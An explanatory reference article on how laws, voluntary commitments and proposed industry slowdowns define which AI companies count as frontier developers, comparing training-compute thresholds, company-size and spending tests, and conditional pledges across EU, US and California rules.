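# Which AI developers count as frontier developers for governance, pledges and collective action

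## Why a pledge needs a list of frontier developers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models. Both terms spread through policy debates around 2023, and lawmakers, companies and campaigners now use them to distinguish a small group of firms from the many thousands that build or sell AI products. Some American states have passed safety laws for frontier developers. Companies have signed promises about handling frontier models, and a growing number of people inside those companies want a way to slow the whole field down. Each of these efforts needs to specify which developers it covers.

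The question is harder because people use "frontier" in two senses. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops on the subject in 2023, distinguished models at the cutting edge from models above some level of risk. They thought the cutting edge was the more workable target for regulation. *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager's summary of a white paper from the same year, bases its definition on risk instead. It defines a frontier model as a highly capable model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as designing chemical weapons or evading human control.

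The two senses diverge further over time. A model that was the best in the world three years ago is no longer at the cutting edge, but if it could help someone make a weapon then, it still can. So a list based on danger keeps getting longer, while a list based on the cutting edge stays about the same length as its members change. The cutting-edge sense fits a slowdown better, because a slowdown is mostly about who pushes the field forward next. Someone still has to decide how far behind the best models a system can be and still count. Toner and Fist distinguished a "thin" frontier, which includes only the models with unprecedented abilities or scale, from a "thicker" one that includes some systems a little way behind.

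### Training compute, and why so few companies compete

A developer trains a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The totals are so large that people write them in powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

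Among models of the same type, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Training compute is also fairly easy to define and measure, as Toner and Fist pointed out, so several laws set their thresholds in floating-point operations (FLOP).

In 2023 Toner and Fist put the cost of the most compute-intensive models at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and Anderljung and colleagues expected the next generation to cost hundreds of millions or more and to require scarce engineers. They concluded that regulation would affect only a handful of well-resourced companies.

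The sums have since grown enormously. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, counted compute commitments of $895 billion at Anthropic and $750 billion at OpenAI in November 2026. Those figures are not the price of a model, since AI companies also need computing power to serve their customers, but they do give an idea of what a newcomer is up against. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, raised $2 billion in July 2025, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. That is a great deal of money for a company a few months old. In November 2026 its Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on a widely cited index that combines nine tests of capability. A few days earlier Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm that runs the index, had put the best model at 58. (Inkling 2 Small is, as its name suggests, probably not the largest model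 the company means to build.)

### Three uses of a list

A list of frontier developers can settle who has duties under a law. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) reported that New York's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, a state safety law that takes effect in January 2027. A company must be able to work out in advance, from facts about itself and its models, whether such a law covers it, and a court must be able to check the answer.

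Voluntary promises depend less on an exact list of developers. At the 2024 Seoul summit, governments persuaded developers to commit to publishing a safety framework for severe risks. According to Longterm Wiki, twenty organisations have agreed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA. One company's safety framework is useful whether or not its rivals publish one, so the organisers lose little by accepting any organisation willing to sign.

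Companies that join a slowdown lose customers, investors and perhaps their lead, and the slowdown achieves little unless the companies that could take their place slow down as well. The list for a joint slowdown should therefore be based on what each company would do if it did not join.

A list made for another purpose may leave out developers that a slowdown needs to cover. New York, for example, has little power over a laboratory in Beijing that neither builds nor sells anything in the state. That gap may be tolerable in a state law, but if the organisers of a slowdown adopted the list of companies covered by New York's law, the laboratory would be free to keep training models while the listed companies held back.

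The Seoul list also fails because it includes NVIDIA, whose main business is selling the chips on which other companies train their models. NVIDIA's signature does no harm on a promise to publish a safety framework, but on a slowdown pledge it would count towards participation even though the leading model developers could carry on as before. NVIDIA would also have an unusually strong reason to refuse, because much of its revenue, which it reported as $115.8 billion for a single quarter of 2026, depends on other companies' demand for compute.

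Using a pledge's list for a law works no better. A slowdown might sensibly begin with the makers of the three or four best models, but a safety law that named only those companies would exempt the fifth, whose model may be just as capable of helping someone attack a hospital's computers. The order at the top also changes too quickly for a statute. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's newest model overtook Google's on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026, within days of the release of both. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted twelve new models between 7 October and 18 November. But all twelve came from the same four companies, which is a good argument for listing developers rather than individual models.

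### Two ways to get the list wrong

Whoever draws up a list can leave out a developer that matters or include many that don't, and the two mistakes harm different people.

If a law leaves out a developer whose models are dangerous, the public bears the harm, and the companies that comply have costs that their competitor avoids. When a slowdown leaves out a developer capable of reaching the frontier, the signers are hurt first because they lose business and position. The public then gets less of a delay than it was promised, and may also get a new leader that cares less about safety than the old ones did.

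A law that covers too many developers makes small companies pay for lawyers, audits and reports, and takes up the regulator's staff time with models that pose little danger. Large firms can afford compliance work that would put a start-up out of business. Toner and Fist saw the automatic exemption of smaller developers as an advantage of a high compute threshold. They and Anderljung and colleagues also worried about regulatory capture, where powerful companies influence the rules in their own favour.

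Heavy obligations also encourage evasion. Toner and Fist give the example of American financial institutions, which must report transactions above $10,000, so many customers split large payments into smaller ones. A developer could try something similar when accounting for its compute.

Toner and Fist described two ways for a regulator to hedge against a bad definition. It can start with a narrow definition and add criteria that cover more models, or start with a broad one and let companies earn an exemption. Either way, they thought the regulator needs the authority to update the criteria regularly. Signers of a pledge have no regulator to do this, so they may be unable to correct a mistake in their list unless they agree on a procedure for amending it when they write it.

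### Free riders and conditional pledges

In 2026, over 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signers acknowledged that competitive pressure prevents any single laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described this situation as a prisoner's dilemma. A company may believe that everyone would be safer if all companies slowed down. But if its rivals slow down, it can win their customers by carrying on, and if they carry on, it loses ground by slowing. Carrying on looks better in both cases, so every company does it, and none gets the slowdown that they might all have preferred.

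A free rider is a company that benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. Most collective efforts can tolerate a few free riders, but a slowdown is more fragile because a free rider may take the lead, and then the others' restraint will have achieved very little.

A conditional pledge is one response. Each signer promises to slow down, but the promise binds nobody until a stated number or share of the invited parties have signed. A company that signs early therefore risks little, because it can go on as before if too few others sign.

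The condition has to refer to an eligible set, meaning the developers, or their staff, whom the organisers invite to sign and against whom they count participation. A claim that 80 per cent have signed has no clear meaning until someone defines that set. Statements of support tend to leave it vague. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI hoped to work on the tools for pacing under the lead of the US government, "alongside other labs and the open-source community". A pledge would have to specify which other labs, and in which countries.

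The list of eligible developers affects how many serious competitors a pledge binds. Suppose that five developers could plausibly lead the field, and that a pledge takes effect when 80% of eligible developers have signed. If only those five are eligible, four must sign, so at most one serious competitor stays out. If the organisers, wanting to be inclusive, also invite fifteen companies that are nowhere near the front, sixteen of the twenty must sign. The pledge could then take effect with the fifteen newcomers and only one serious competitor, which would have to slow down while its four rivals kept going.

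The pledge can also fail when all five serious competitors sign. If five of the newcomers refuse, only fifteen of the twenty developers have signed, and the pledge never takes effect. So a pledge with a long list can fail to bind the developers that matter, even though the list includes all of them. Raising the threshold to 100% doesn't help, because any one of the twenty could then block the pledge.

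The condition also does nothing about developers outside the eligible set. They have promised nothing, so meeting the threshold does not affect them.

### Twelve developers

Twelve companies come up repeatedly in these arguments. Six are American, five Chinese and one French. Not all are frontier developers under every test. Most of the release dates below for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which compiled them from the companies' announcements.

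- OpenAI (United States) makes ChatGPT. On 17 November 2026 it released GPT-6.2 Astra, for the hardest work, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.
- Anthropic (United States) makes the Claude models. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, led the Artificial Analysis index later that month with 65 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.
- Google (United States) makes Gemini. It calls Gemini 4 Carbon, of 10 November, its most capable reasoning model, and followed it on 18 November with the faster Gemini 4 Neon.
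- Meta (United States) owns Facebook and Instagram and makes the Muse models. Muse Wonder is its highest-ranked model. Muse Ember, which ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) covered on its release in November, is its smallest.
- xAI (United States) is Elon Musk's AI company and makes Grok. SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, and its website now carries the name SpaceXAI. Grok 4.7 was on the public rankings in late November. Musk said that month that the next version, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reported.
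- Thinking Machines (United States) is the start-up that Mira Murati, a former OpenAI executive, founded in February 2025. It introduced Inkling 2 Small on 5 November 2026 and the still smaller Inkling 2 Mini later in the month.
- Mistral (France) is the only European company of the twelve. It is best known for open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run or modify them.
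- Alibaba (China) is an e-commerce and cloud-computing group and makes the Qwen models. It launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without releasing the parameters.
- DeepSeek (China) publishes its models' parameters. DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash on 10 September as the smallest of a new family, with V4.1-Pro still to come.
- Moonshot (China) is a start-up and makes Kimi. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-scoring Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index in late November, at 47.
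- Zhipu (China), which also trades as Z.ai, makes the GLM models. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash tied at 32 on the same index in October. Tom's Hardware relayed a Reuters report that Zhipu had postponed releases because it could not get enough advanced chips.
- Xiaomi (China) sells phones and cars and makes the MiMo models, most recently the V2.6 series.

These companies are a good test of any proposed list because the obvious measures, company size and model capability, rank them differently. Xiaomi is much larger than Moonshot but has weaker models. When SpaceX bought xAI, xAI became part of a much larger company, but the purchase did not itself improve its models.

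Capability rankings also differ. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the Artificial Analysis index in October. Arena, where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, produced a very different order in late November. According to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google and Meta held the first four places in Arena's overall ranking, and OpenAI had none in the top ten. Arena's ranking is based on users' preferences, so it is weak evidence about raw capability, but anyone who proposes to invite "the top five developers" will have to specify which ranking they mean. The dispute over measures is about whether to use training compute, company size or model rank, and how to combine them if no single measure is enough.

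The other dispute is about which country's companies to invite first. One side would start with the leading American developers, which are few, hold most of the top places and answer to the same government. The other side wants to include Chinese developers from the beginning, because American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. How strong that fear should be depends on how far behind the Chinese companies are (Tom's Hardware gave estimates from three to nine months), whether they would catch up once the leaders slowed, and how much people in each country are prepared to give up.

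## Defining the frontier by training compute

A compute threshold covers any model whose training took more than a stated number of operations. It is the most common test in AI law so far, mainly for practical reasons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) explains those reasons to California's governor, who had asked for advice in the month he vetoed a state AI safety bill. It suggests checking when a developer first knows the figure a threshold depends on, how hard the figure is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it.

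A developer can estimate training compute before training starts because it has to budget for chips. It can't test a model for dangerous abilities until the model exists, or count users until after release. This advantage of compute matters most for a law that regulates training itself.

There are accepted methods for counting operations. Verifying the count is harder, but the firms that run data centres can see roughly how much computing a customer uses. Bommasani and colleagues thought verification mattered because an earlier AI law in New York had let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and compliance was poor.

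Even so, they concluded that compute thresholds "should not be used alone". Training compute differs greatly between models for text, images and video, and it doesn't measure how many people use a model or for what. They recommended that lawmakers use compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look. Some reviewers of their draft called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted a firmer rejection, but all agreed that the flaws were serious.

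### Estimating the number

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of words into which developers divide text. The six comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce the model's output. It then does roughly twice as much work to calculate how each parameter should change, which makes six operations in all. (Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and then only that part counts.)

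Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, put the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15 trillion is about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the size of AI models, gives 3.8 × 10^25 for the same model. Both figures are well above the threshold of 10^25 in European law and well below the 10^26 used in an American presidential order. With the same amount of data, a model would need about 110 billion parameters to reach the European threshold and 1.1 trillion to reach the American one.

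When the developer has not published those figures, a second method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the length of the training run and the share of the chips' capacity that the developer used. Epoch used hardware and training time to estimate the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

### How the European threshold works

The EU's AI Act relies on training compute at two levels. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower level at 10^23 FLOP. A model trained with more than that normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. Exceptions are possible in both directions. For example, a system that only transcribes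 speech is not general-purpose even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it.

Only the higher level resembles a definition of the frontier. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as posing systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

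A developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explained that this argument must rest on what the model can do, so a company's small size presumably doesn't help its case. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, under a provision that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces.

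The Commission can also add models below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, if their capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (European Commission, 2024) lists the number of users and access to tools among the possible considerations. Crossing 10^25 FLOP shifts the burden of proof to the developer, but capability and impact can still determine whether a model is included. The threshold's role is therefore close to that of the first filter the California group had in mind.

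The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because algorithms have improved. It had not changed it by 27 July 2026, when the European Commission's online text of the provision, *Article 51*, still gave 10^25. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and access to models, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

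The organisers of a pledge could copy this arrangement by inviting every developer with a model above a training-compute threshold, hearing objections, and adding any frontier developer below it. But they would need somebody to do the Commission's job, and the companies would have to trust that person's judgement.

### The American number

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Both thresholds were meant to apply only until the Department of Commerce wrote its own definition.

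The order relied more heavily on its compute threshold than the EU does. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that developers had to report a general-purpose model only if its training compute exceeded 10^26 operations, whereas the EU can also cover models below its threshold. This made the American rule easier to apply but also easier to avoid.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, so this federal threshold no longer applies. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, uses the same 10^26 figure alongside a test of company size.

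The tenfold difference between the two thresholds produces very different lists. Epoch's list, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP. They came from twelve developers, including seven of the twelve that this reference follows: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu. Only two of the 33 had an estimate above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch called the second estimate speculative. Epoch could not give a figure for several others, including some of Google's and OpenAI's best models. Still, a 10^26 threshold applied strictly to the public estimates would have included only xAI and Anthropic, and left out OpenAI and Google.

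### More models every year

Developers have been increasing the training compute of leading models by a factor of four or five each year. At that rate, the largest training run grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so a fixed compute threshold soon covers models far behind the frontier.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, tried to forecast how quickly this would happen. They projected the total computing power available for AI and assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go into training released models. They then divided that share among large and small models in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. A thousand runs of their simulation gave these totals, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets:

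| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The two forecasts are close for the end of 2026, but both draw on Epoch's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

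There is little evidence since then to test the forecast. Epoch's count of 33 models above 10^25 by mid-2025 is consistent with reaching 45 by the end of that year, and Epoch could not rule out another 22. The two estimates above 10^26 are consistent with seven by December. But these counts cover only the first few months of a forecast that runs to 2028, and later counts are difficult because many developers don't publish the necessary figures. The dozen models that four companies released within six weeks in autumn 2026 don't help test the forecast either, because Epoch counts training runs and several of those releases may have started from the same one.

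Both forecasts also count models, but the usual complaint about a fixed threshold is that it covers more and more companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models on Epoch's list. If the leaders keep releasing most of the large models, the number of companies above the threshold will grow much more slowly than the model counts in the table. It will probably still grow, because the same amount of computing gets cheaper every year.

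One response is to raise the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal to move the European threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Another response is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimated that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with wide intervals spanning 6 to 35. With a factor of about three, the rule would cover only six to eight a year.

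A relative threshold moves with the largest training run, so it suits a slowdown better than it suits a safety law. But if the leaders stop increasing their compute, companies behind them come within a factor of ten of the largest run, and the number of invited companies would rise while the pledge was running. The organisers might welcome this, since those companies are the most likely to catch up. Applying the threshold also requires knowing the size of the largest run, which its developer may prefer to keep secret.

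### Strong models below the threshold

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Bommasani and colleagues listed Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1 among the frontier models of March 2025. QwQ-32B has 32 billion parameters, so by the formula above it would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times Caputo's figure for leading models, so QwQ-32B was very probably below the threshold.

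Epoch's 33 models include two from Mistral but none from Alibaba or DeepSeek, although some from those two companies may be among the 22 uncertain ones. Anyone who drew up a pledge in mid-2025 using the best public estimates of which models exceeded 10^25 would therefore have invited Mistral and left out DeepSeek, whose model the California group considered to be at the frontier. Leaving out DeepSeek would be a serious mistake in a slowdown, and this is the best evidence here against using compute alone.

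Lawmakers can add a second test, based on performance, to cover efficient models. An early version of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed, also covered any model that its developer could expect to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Because the comparison was fixed to 2024, a dangerous model would still be covered if later gains in efficiency let developers train it with less compute. But developers would have had to predict performance, which is much less certain than predicting compute.

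Defenders of a compute-based definition can also point out that when a small developer finds a more efficient method, a large one can often adopt it and apply ten times as much compute. Compute may therefore be a better guide to who will lead next year than to which models are dangerous today. That is somewhat useful to the organisers of a slowdown, but the argument depends on the leaders learning of the new method quickly.

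Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes training compute even harder to count. The new model gains some of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and another 10^24 to train a small one on its outputs. Counting only the second run would put the small model far below both thresholds, even though it could not have become so capable without the first.

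The European guidelines deal with part of this. As Technology's Legal Edge explained, a smaller variant of a larger model still counts as general-purpose if the larger one did. This is workable when one company makes both models and knows what it spent. It is much less so when a developer collects answers from a competitor's model, because it doesn't know the competitor's figure and has no wish to report what it did. (How far Chinese developers depend on distillation is disputed.)

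### Computing after training

A model can also become more capable without further training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and a user can have a model attempt the same problem many times and keep the best result. Both methods use computing power when the model runs, but the thresholds count only the computing power used to make it.

Caputo argued in January 2025 that the turn to reasoning could undermine definitions based on training compute. Companies were reportedly getting smaller gains from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and were turning to reasoning instead. If that continued, he expected more companies to produce frontier models, and regulators would no longer be able to find them by looking for the biggest training runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which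 an ability that would otherwise require 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the developer uses enough computing at run time. None of the European, American and British thresholds or codes that Ansari reviewed attached any duty to computing at run time.

Part of the problem is the wording of the AI Act, which refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. Computing used to teach a model to reason is training in the ordinary sense, but Caputo thought that covering reasoning models this way would stretch the language quite far. Computing that a model uses to answer a customer's question is harder to include, partly because the amount depends on the customer.

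Ansari proposes keeping the threshold as a first check and adding duties that apply when companies run their models. The early reasoning models give some support for keeping the threshold. Epoch couldn't estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3, but put both on its list because they were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, whose training compute it estimated at 3.8 × 10^25. The reasoning came on top of a large training run, so a threshold of 10^25 would have covered these models anyway. Whether that remains true depends on how small a model can be and still benefit from long reasoning.

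### Who checks the figures

All of these rules depend on developers reporting honestly. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical check on reported compute, and that Britain's voluntary approach included no way to deal with a developer that stopped cooperating.

Outside estimates are too rough to settle a close case. When a developer publishes nothing useful, Epoch can infer training compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the European threshold; the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Errors of that size matter less for a model like Grok-3, whose training compute Epoch estimated from hardware and training time at more than four times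 the American threshold.

Some ways to check training compute already exist. Cloud companies record which chips a customer uses and for how long for billing, and Ansari rates these records as usable now. In tests, software could also recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, although nobody has tested it systematically against customers who were trying to hide their training. The billing records don't cover companies that train in their own data centres, and a customer can divide its work among several providers. Chips that count their own operations would close much of this gap, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough were in use.

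Misreporting training compute is riskier for a company under a law than under a pledge. The European Commission can demand documents and impose fines, whereas the signers of a pledge would have to rely on outside auditors or on employees willing to speak up. The signers would at least need to agree on one method of counting compute before they signed, or each company could choose the method that gave it the smallest number.

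### A limit for everyone

The thresholds so far are meant to single out a few leading developers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead uses thresholds to restrict AI training. The paper, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, proposes a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24.

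The draft treaty would prohibit training runs starting at a tenth of the European compute threshold and a hundredth of the American one. GPT-4 took about twenty times as much compute as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing AI applications, but nobody in the participating countries could train a new model above the limit, whether they worked at OpenAI or at a university.

A low limit makes sense if the aim is to prevent anyone from building a superintelligent system. A limit just below the current frontier would leave every other developer free to catch up, and better algorithms would soon make the permitted models dangerous too. A much lower limit leaves a safety margin against both. It also removes the need to decide who counts as a frontier developer, because it applies to a training run regardless of who carries it out.

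Thresholds this low would bring far more people under supervision. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and the monitoring in MIRI's draft would begin at a tenth of that. Governments would have to detect fairly small projects in countries that don't trust each other, and Ansari found that the tools most needed to verify a treaty were also the least developed. A pledge among a few companies could hardly use the same thresholds, because its signers would have to stop training large models altogether while every other company could continue.

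## Defining the frontier by company size or spending

An entity-based threshold covers a developer because of its revenue, research spending or some other property of the business, and the duties apply to the developer's frontier work as a whole. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would limit large training runs no matter who carries them out.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that American law should define the frontier by company size or spending. Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office, and he has since become head of strategic futures at OpenAI (Hashim, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*), a company that such a law would cover.

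### Why regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin with strong models that fall below compute thresholds. Their main example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations.

They also doubt that lawmakers can define training compute clearly. When compute thresholds first appeared, people assumed that pretraining used about 99 per cent of the compute. By 2025 industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 per cent. Developers now use models to write training data for other models, and lawmakers have to decide whether that compute counts. The same question arises when a run fails and restarts halfway, and when a model keeps learning after its release. If a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, someone must also decide whether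 to count a small model that uses the design. Each state could answer differently, and a company would have good reason to prefer whichever answer kept it below the threshold.

A law could cover dangerous models directly, but researchers disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Such a law would also reward developers for not testing their models for these abilities. This is a serious drawback for any list of frontier developers based on danger, because the public relies on the large developers for much of what it knows about these risks.

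Some risks come from a developer's practices or from a combination of models, rather than from a single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm from a developer with poor security, or an unvetted employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if someone pairs a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge with a weak model that has it.

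Ball and Ramakrishnan also considered rules on the uses of AI, and thought these would burden far more people. Under HB 1709, a bill Texas considered in 2025, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm helps determine who sees the advertisement.

One argument for regulating companies rather than models is that AI developers resemble banks more than drug makers. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, and a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does later. A failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole institution. AI developers change their models constantly, so a law aimed at models has to define when an updated model becomes a new one. Lawmakers can avoid that problem by requiring companies to report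 regularly on whatever they are training, storing or running.

The points about security, combined models and updates are good reasons to regulate everything a frontier developer does, but weaker reasons to choose developers by size. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a spending test, but accept that a law could select companies by training compute and still regulate the whole company. The case for a spending test therefore depends mostly on how well spending can replace training compute as the criterion.

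### A billion dollars a year

The sample wording in the paper covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and lawmakers could choose another, count only spending on compute, or combine the two.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Legislators who aren't engineers can also understand it more easily. A high spending threshold exempts start-ups, as a high compute threshold does, and leaves the regulator only a few developers to watch (they estimate five to ten in the United States).

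A company might try to stay under a size or spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. The paper argues that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for instance through the common control tests in banking. An attempt would also be fairly obvious, since there are so few developers to watch. This is a good answer for a law, but a pledge would need its own clause binding each signer's parent and subsidiaries.

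The spending is hard to measure. Google uses its data centres both to train models and to answer customers' questions, and the same engineers may work on both. Someone has to divide the costs between them, which raises much the same questions as counting operations. But OpenAI and Anthropic have committed so much to compute that they would almost certainly exceed $1 billion however the costs were divided. Disputes would mainly concern companies near that threshold.

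If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, the authors think a rule for big spenders would still be necessary for the leaders but no longer adequate by itself. A second rule could cover the smaller companies while there were few of them, but the authors doubt that their number would stay small. Governments might then restrict who can possess or use powerful models, which would reduce personal liberty somewhat and would probably fail unless other countries did the same. The measure the authors support without much reservation is heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" to the question of how to regulate everyone behind the frontier.

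That is a large gap in a safety law. It matters less for a slowdown, where the worry is that a small company might take the lead, because taking the lead is expensive.

### California's two tests

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, combines training compute with revenue. Under its definitions, as reproduced by the California Department of Technology, a frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

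Revenue matters only once a company has met the compute test. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new frontier model, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. A large frontier developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the maximum penalty for a large developer at $1 million per violation.

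In early July 2025, SB 53 covered anyone who had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that a state assembly committee then added a $100 million revenue threshold to spare smaller start-ups. By September the threshold was $500 million. A second analysis by the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among several concessions to the bill's opponents, who also got the independent audits removed and the maximum penalty reduced from $10 million. The threshold was therefore negotiated, and it has no particular connection with how dangerous a company's models are.

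The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected that the law should consider the risk of the model, not the size of its developer. They gave DeepSeek as an example of a small company with a powerful model. The California Report had already warned that company-level thresholds may miss such developers and catch large firms from other industries that are only trying out AI.

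DeepSeek is a poor example to use against SB 53. It had no model on Epoch's list even at 10^25 operations, so the law would probably not have covered it regardless of revenue. SB 53 also doesn't exempt small companies that meet its compute threshold, since they still have the lighter duties.

### Keeping the definitions current

An earlier draft would have let California's attorney general rewrite the definition by regulation. It also would have required a proposal to the legislature if poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier, began to pose a substantial catastrophic risk. Under the final law, the Department of Technology only recommends changes to the definitions each year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

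The department took public comments until 1 June 2026 and must deliver its first report by 1 January 2027. It does not appear to have published any recommendations yet. The law requires it to consider much the same three criteria as the California Report: whether developers can tell early if they are covered, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify who meets it. The department must also adopt the federal definition, if there is one, as far as that suits the law's purposes. Revenue does well on most of these criteria. A company knows in January what it earned last year, and a listed company publishes the figure.

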